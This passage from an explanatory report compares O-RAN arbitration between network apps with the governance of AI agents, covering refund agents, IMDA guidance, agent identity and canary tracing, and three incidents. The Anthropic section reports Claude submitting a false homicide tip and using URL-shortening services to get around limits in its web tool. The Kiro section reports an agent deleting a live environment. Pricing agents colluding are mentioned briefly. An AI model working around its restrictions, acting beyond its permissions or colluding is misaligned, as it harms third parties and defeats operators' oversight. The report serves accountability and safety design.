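A company that runs both refund agents can have all five features. Suppose every refund must go through its payment system. Each request contains a customer number and an amount, a gateway can hold the request back, and the company can count refunds and repeat complaints. An arbiter like xTRUCE would need few changes to work there. It would put legally required refunds first, then the company's spending limits, then the two agents' own targets.

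This arrangement fails if the support agent promises a customer 200 euros in a chat message. By the time the gateway has a request to check, the customer already expects the money. The company may still have to answer for the promise. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website misinformed the passenger about fares. An operator can therefore be accountable for a mistake that it had no technical means of stopping in time.

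The list of settings is probably the hardest feature to recreate. Engineers can list all of a cell's parameters, but nobody can list everything a "computer use agent" might change, because it clicks, scrolls and types in a browser as a person would. A company can recover part of the list by giving the agent a few defined tools instead. IMDA advises enforcing this kind of limit through access controls, since an agent may bypass or "forget" an instruction in its prompt.

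Methods for tracing causes would also work less well. Riggio's method needs frequent KPIs and a similar cell for comparison. If an agent sends a single misleading email, there is no series of measurements or similar case to compare, and the damage may appear weeks later. The Shapley value can't divide the harm between two agents until someone has quantified it.

Companies can also avoid the need for an arbiter by keeping agents apart. In one of IMDA's case studies, the drug company MSD restricts vendors' agents to their own platforms by default, because actions that cross platforms may not have been tested exhaustively. MSD is also adding a gateway that checks agents' actions against its policies, and will not enable the higher levels of autonomy until the gateway is in place. Restricting agents to their own platforms is like running vendor A's and vendor B's applications in distant cells.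 It prevents many conflicts, but MSD has to make an exception or use its own staff for any task that needs more than one platform.

### Infrastructure for agents without a RIC

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan et al., 2025) proposes shared systems and protocols that would do for agents in general much of what a RIC does for xApps. The paper compares this infrastructure to HTTPS, the protocol that secures web traffic. The infrastructure would have three functions, each with a rough counterpart in O-RAN.

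| Function | O-RAN counterpart | Difficulty for general agents |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute actions to an agent, its user or another party | Registration during onboarding, and the request log | No single body registers all agents |
| Shape agents' interactions | The arbiter | Agents from different companies may have no arbiter in common |
| Detect and remedy harmful actions | KPI monitoring, and restoring earlier settings | Many actions are irreversible |

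Attribution has attracted the most practical work. IMDA recommends giving each agent a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity linked to a person, a department or a supervising agent. A RIC gives each xApp a similar identity, but xApps don't usually create other xApps. An AI agent may start several sub-agents or act for several people with different permissions, and IMDA notes that existing identity systems have trouble with both. In early 2026 the US standards institute NIST began an AI Agent Standards Initiative, which includes work on agents' identity and authorisation. A common standard would let companies recognise each other's agents, but the O-RAN specifications show that an identity standard can exist without settling whose request should prevail.

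*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace unregistered agents. An investigator places distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The vendor that provides the agent then searches its records for the canary to find the responsible account. In tests, canaries made of distinctive words worked almost perfectly when the owner was not trying to hide. For owners who are trying to hide, the paper proposes canaries based on meaning, which survive paraphrasing. An owner can filter these out only by making the agent worse at its task.

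The method needs the vendor's cooperation, and somebody has to notice the agent while it is still reading. It identifies the agent's owner, which is easy in O-RAN because the platform already has a record of which vendor supplied each application. An investigator would still have to work out whether that agent caused the harm.

In *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025), Lewis Hammond and colleagues divide failures among agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Agents that miscoordinate share a goal but get in each other's way, while agents in conflict have different goals, like the energy saver and the load balancer. O-RAN research has much less to offer on collusion. IMDA gives the example of competing companies' pricing agents, which could watch each other's prices and settle on higher ones, at customers' expense, without any instruction to collude. An arbiter would miss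 this because it looks for incompatible requests, and these agents' actions are compatible.

IMDA's framework for agentic AI, launched in January 2026 (MDDI, *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*), treats responsibility much as telecoms law does. An organisation that deploys an agent remains accountable for what the agent does and should settle its vendors' obligations by contract. The framework is voluntary, but Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* points out that organisations remain legally accountable for their agents. In May 2026 IMDA added a section on risks from multiple agents, including behaviours "that cannot be predicted from testing each agent individually". Vendors A and B had the same problem when each tested its xApp alone.

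IMDA's diagram of the supply chain shows model developers, platform providers, tooling providers, system providers, deployers and users, but it has no separate place for a company whose software decides between other companies' agents. The US Department of Homeland Security's framework has the same gap. A deployer that follows either one closely could still forget to ask who answers for such software.

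### Two automated processes at AWS

In October 2025, a conflict between two automated processes disrupted Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. Neither was described as an AI agent, and AWS owned both. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* traces the failure to the software that manages internet addresses for DynamoDB, a database on which many other AWS services depend. A program called the Planner regularly writes plans that assign traffic to servers. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, work independently to put these plans into effect. The failure then happened in four steps:

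1. One Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the plan in force, and began to apply it. Unusual delays held it up.
2. A second Enactor applied a much newer plan and started to delete old ones.
3. The delayed Enactor, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the newer plan with its old one.
4. The second Enactor's clean-up deleted that old plan, which removed every address for the database in the region.

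The automation could not repair the damage. Engineers identified the address records as the source within 50 minutes and restored them after just over two and a half hours. But the failure had spread, and the event lasted about 14 and a half hours. The system that manages AWS's servers became too overloaded to make progress, and AWS had no established procedure for recovering it. Later, health checks alternated between failing and passing, so the network kept removing working equipment and putting it back. Engineers stopped this by turning off the automatic removal.

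The Enactors shared a goal, so this was miscoordination. The immediate mistake resembles the energy saver's, because the delayed Enactor acted on outdated information. AWS had most of the features in the first table, including structured records, a known set of addresses, a single owner and good measurements. Each update also went through a mechanism that kept the records consistent when several Enactors wrote at once, but it did not reject old plans. A rule that compared the two plans' ages at the time of each write would have prevented the overwrite, so a place to intercept requests is of little use without the right check.

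Single ownership did make the aftermath simpler. AWS held all the records and had no vendor to blame, and it explained the failure in detail and apologised. It disabled the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could fix the fault. It also said it would limit how much capacity one network load balancer can remove when health checks fail, much as an operator might cap an xApp's changes to a setting.

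### Did Amazon's coding tool or its user cause an outage?

A smaller AWS incident in December 2025 also involved only one company, but its cause is disputed. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system* summarises a Financial Times report about Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool. According to the newspaper, engineers had let Kiro make changes by itself, and it deleted and recreated the environment it was working on. TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools* adds that the newspaper relied on four unnamed people and that Amazon never published its internal report. Amazon rejected the newspaper's account the day after it appeared.

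| Question | The newspaper's sources | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| What went wrong? | Engineers let an AI agent act without intervening | A user error: a role had the wrong access settings |
| How serious was it? | A 13-hour interruption | A brief, "extremely limited event" in one cost-tracking service in one region |
| Was there another outage? | Yes, there were at least two | No second event affected AWS |
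| Did it matter that the tool was AI? | Yes, because the agent acted on its own | No, because any developer tool or manual action could have caused it |

The accounts differ on the second outage, and the public evidence doesn't settle the disagreement. Both can be right about the main cause because, as with the dropped emergency call, the failure required two things: Kiro's deletion of the environment and the access that allowed it. Gizmodo accepts that a person could have made the same mistake but objects that an AI agent made this one. The Decoder reports that Amazon also said it had no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools, and a single incident can't show whether they are.

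Amazon later made peer review mandatory for access to live systems. This precaution is sensible under either account, since a second engineer might have questioned the access or the plan to delete the environment.

Calling this incident "user error" had little effect on who answered for it, because Amazon made the tool, employed the engineers and ran the service. The label would have mattered far more if a customer's engineers had used Kiro on the customer's own system, because Amazon could have given the same explanation and the customer would have been responsible. An operator would be in the customer's position if its xApp vendor blamed the permissions, so its contract with the vendor should say who chooses the permissions and who must warn that they are too wide.

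### A false murder tip in Philadelphia

On 18 July 2026 the AI company Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page belonged to a Philadelphia police website that collects tips about unsolved murders. The model filled in the form and indicated that it might have information about a case, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The police later found the tip in the site's records, where it had been marked as spam and not forwarded to them.

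Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the test. *Philadelphia police say website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI* (Cunningham) reports that the company also said then that it would publish an account two days later. The police objected that they had heard nothing for months, according to Landymore (2026) in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip*. Their statement said that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to the police. Police officials also met Anthropic's representatives, according to Rosenberg (2026) in *AI Agent Sends Fake Unsolved Homicide Tip to Philadelphia Police*.

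Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers this kind of behaviour and three others, and says the cases found so far had minimal real-world impact. The company notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House. It did not name the organisations, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. It attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which Claude works around a restriction instead of stopping, and is changing Claude's training to make this less likely. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that the company has also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations.

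There is little doubt that Anthropic was responsible here, because it built the model and ran the test. The dispute is about the delay, which includes the time taken to detect the tip and to report it. Better monitoring would speed up detection, and a deadline would speed up reporting. The contract for the two xApps sets such a deadline, but a website's owner generally has no contract with the companies whose agents visit it, and may not know that an agent has visited.

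An agent can also get past a checkpoint. In Anthropic's report, Claude used URL-shortening services, which replace a web address with a shorter one, to get around limits in its web-fetching tool. Some xApps also bypass the platform, but their developers design them to do so, and a reviewer can look for the bypass in the code. Claude found its workaround during a task, so a reviewer would have to watch what it does.

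### Duties for refund agents and for agents on the web

The duties in the O-RAN contract can be adapted to other agents, though some work much better inside one company than on the open web. The terms and numbers below are invented.

| Duty | Two refund agents in one company | An agent that uses other companies' websites |
|---|---|---|
| Own the arbiter | The payments manager answers for the rules and for the software that applies them | The deployer can restrict only its own agent |
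| Record decisions | The gateway logs every refund request, including those it rejects | The deployer logs every page the agent opens and every form it submits |
| Test combinations | Both agents handle the same old complaints before either gets an update | The deployer uses copies of websites, but can't know which other agents will be there |
| Limit permissions | No refund above €100, and no promise of one in a chat, without approval | The agent can read pages but needs approval to submit a form |
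| Stop an agent | The manager on duty can stop both agents and cancel unpaid refunds | The deployer can stop the agent but can't take back what it has sent |
| Report failures | Each vendor tells the company within one hour | The deployer tells the website's owner within one day of finding a problem |

The three incidents most strongly support limiting agents' permissions. If Kiro had lacked permission to delete the environment, or if Claude had needed approval to submit forms, neither would have done what it did, whatever the reason for its choice. Dayos, a company that sells software for automating office work, applies this principle to its own IT support. In a case study for IMDA, it says its agent handles about 60 percent of requests, such as password resets, without an engineer. For another 30 percent, the agent diagnoses the problem and an engineer approves the repair. The agent does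 not handle the remaining 10 percent, which include security changes. Dayos sorts requests by how much damage a mistake could do, whether staff could reverse it and whether a person could realistically check each step.

People who approve hundreds of harmless requests may stop reading them. IMDA calls the tendency to trust a usually reliable system "automation bias". It suggests requiring approval only for important steps, such as irreversible actions, and regularly checking that reviewers are still effective.

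One person can have authority over the arbiter without everything depending on one piece of software. AWS runs three independent Enactors so that its address system can survive the failure of one. A company that sends every refund through a single gateway can't pay any if the gateway breaks, so it needs a fallback, such as letting staff approve small refunds by hand. The fallback also needs a log so that no one can use it to bypass the arbiter unnoticed.

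Testing combinations of agents helps only if the company knows which agents will meet. An agent on the web may meet agents that did not exist when its developer tested it, but its deployer can still test it with the agents it meets most often and release updates to a few users first.

The difficulty of tracing faults probably carries over to AI agents in other shared systems, even though most of the evidence on xApps comes from simulations and O-RAN's interfaces are unusually orderly. If researchers cannot reliably trace a fault among three rApps in a simulated network, they are unlikely to do better with agents that write emails and browse the web.

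The objection holds for the measured results. Riggio's accuracy figures come from a simulated mobile network, so they don't measure how often a company could trace a failure among general agents. ACCoRD's small gains over fixed rules also don't show that a trained arbiter would be worth having for refunds.

The objection is weaker against the duties in the table, because the incidents at AWS and Anthropic support several of them without relying on evidence from telecoms. But a few well-publicised cases can't show how often agents fail or how much harm the duties would prevent. The accounts of MSD and Dayos describe the companies' own systems and don't compare them with other methods.

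A company can collect better evidence from its own agents by counting conflicts, rejected requests and the times a person overrules an agent. But if reviewers almost never overrule the refund agents, the agents may be making good decisions, or the reviewers may have stopped checking.
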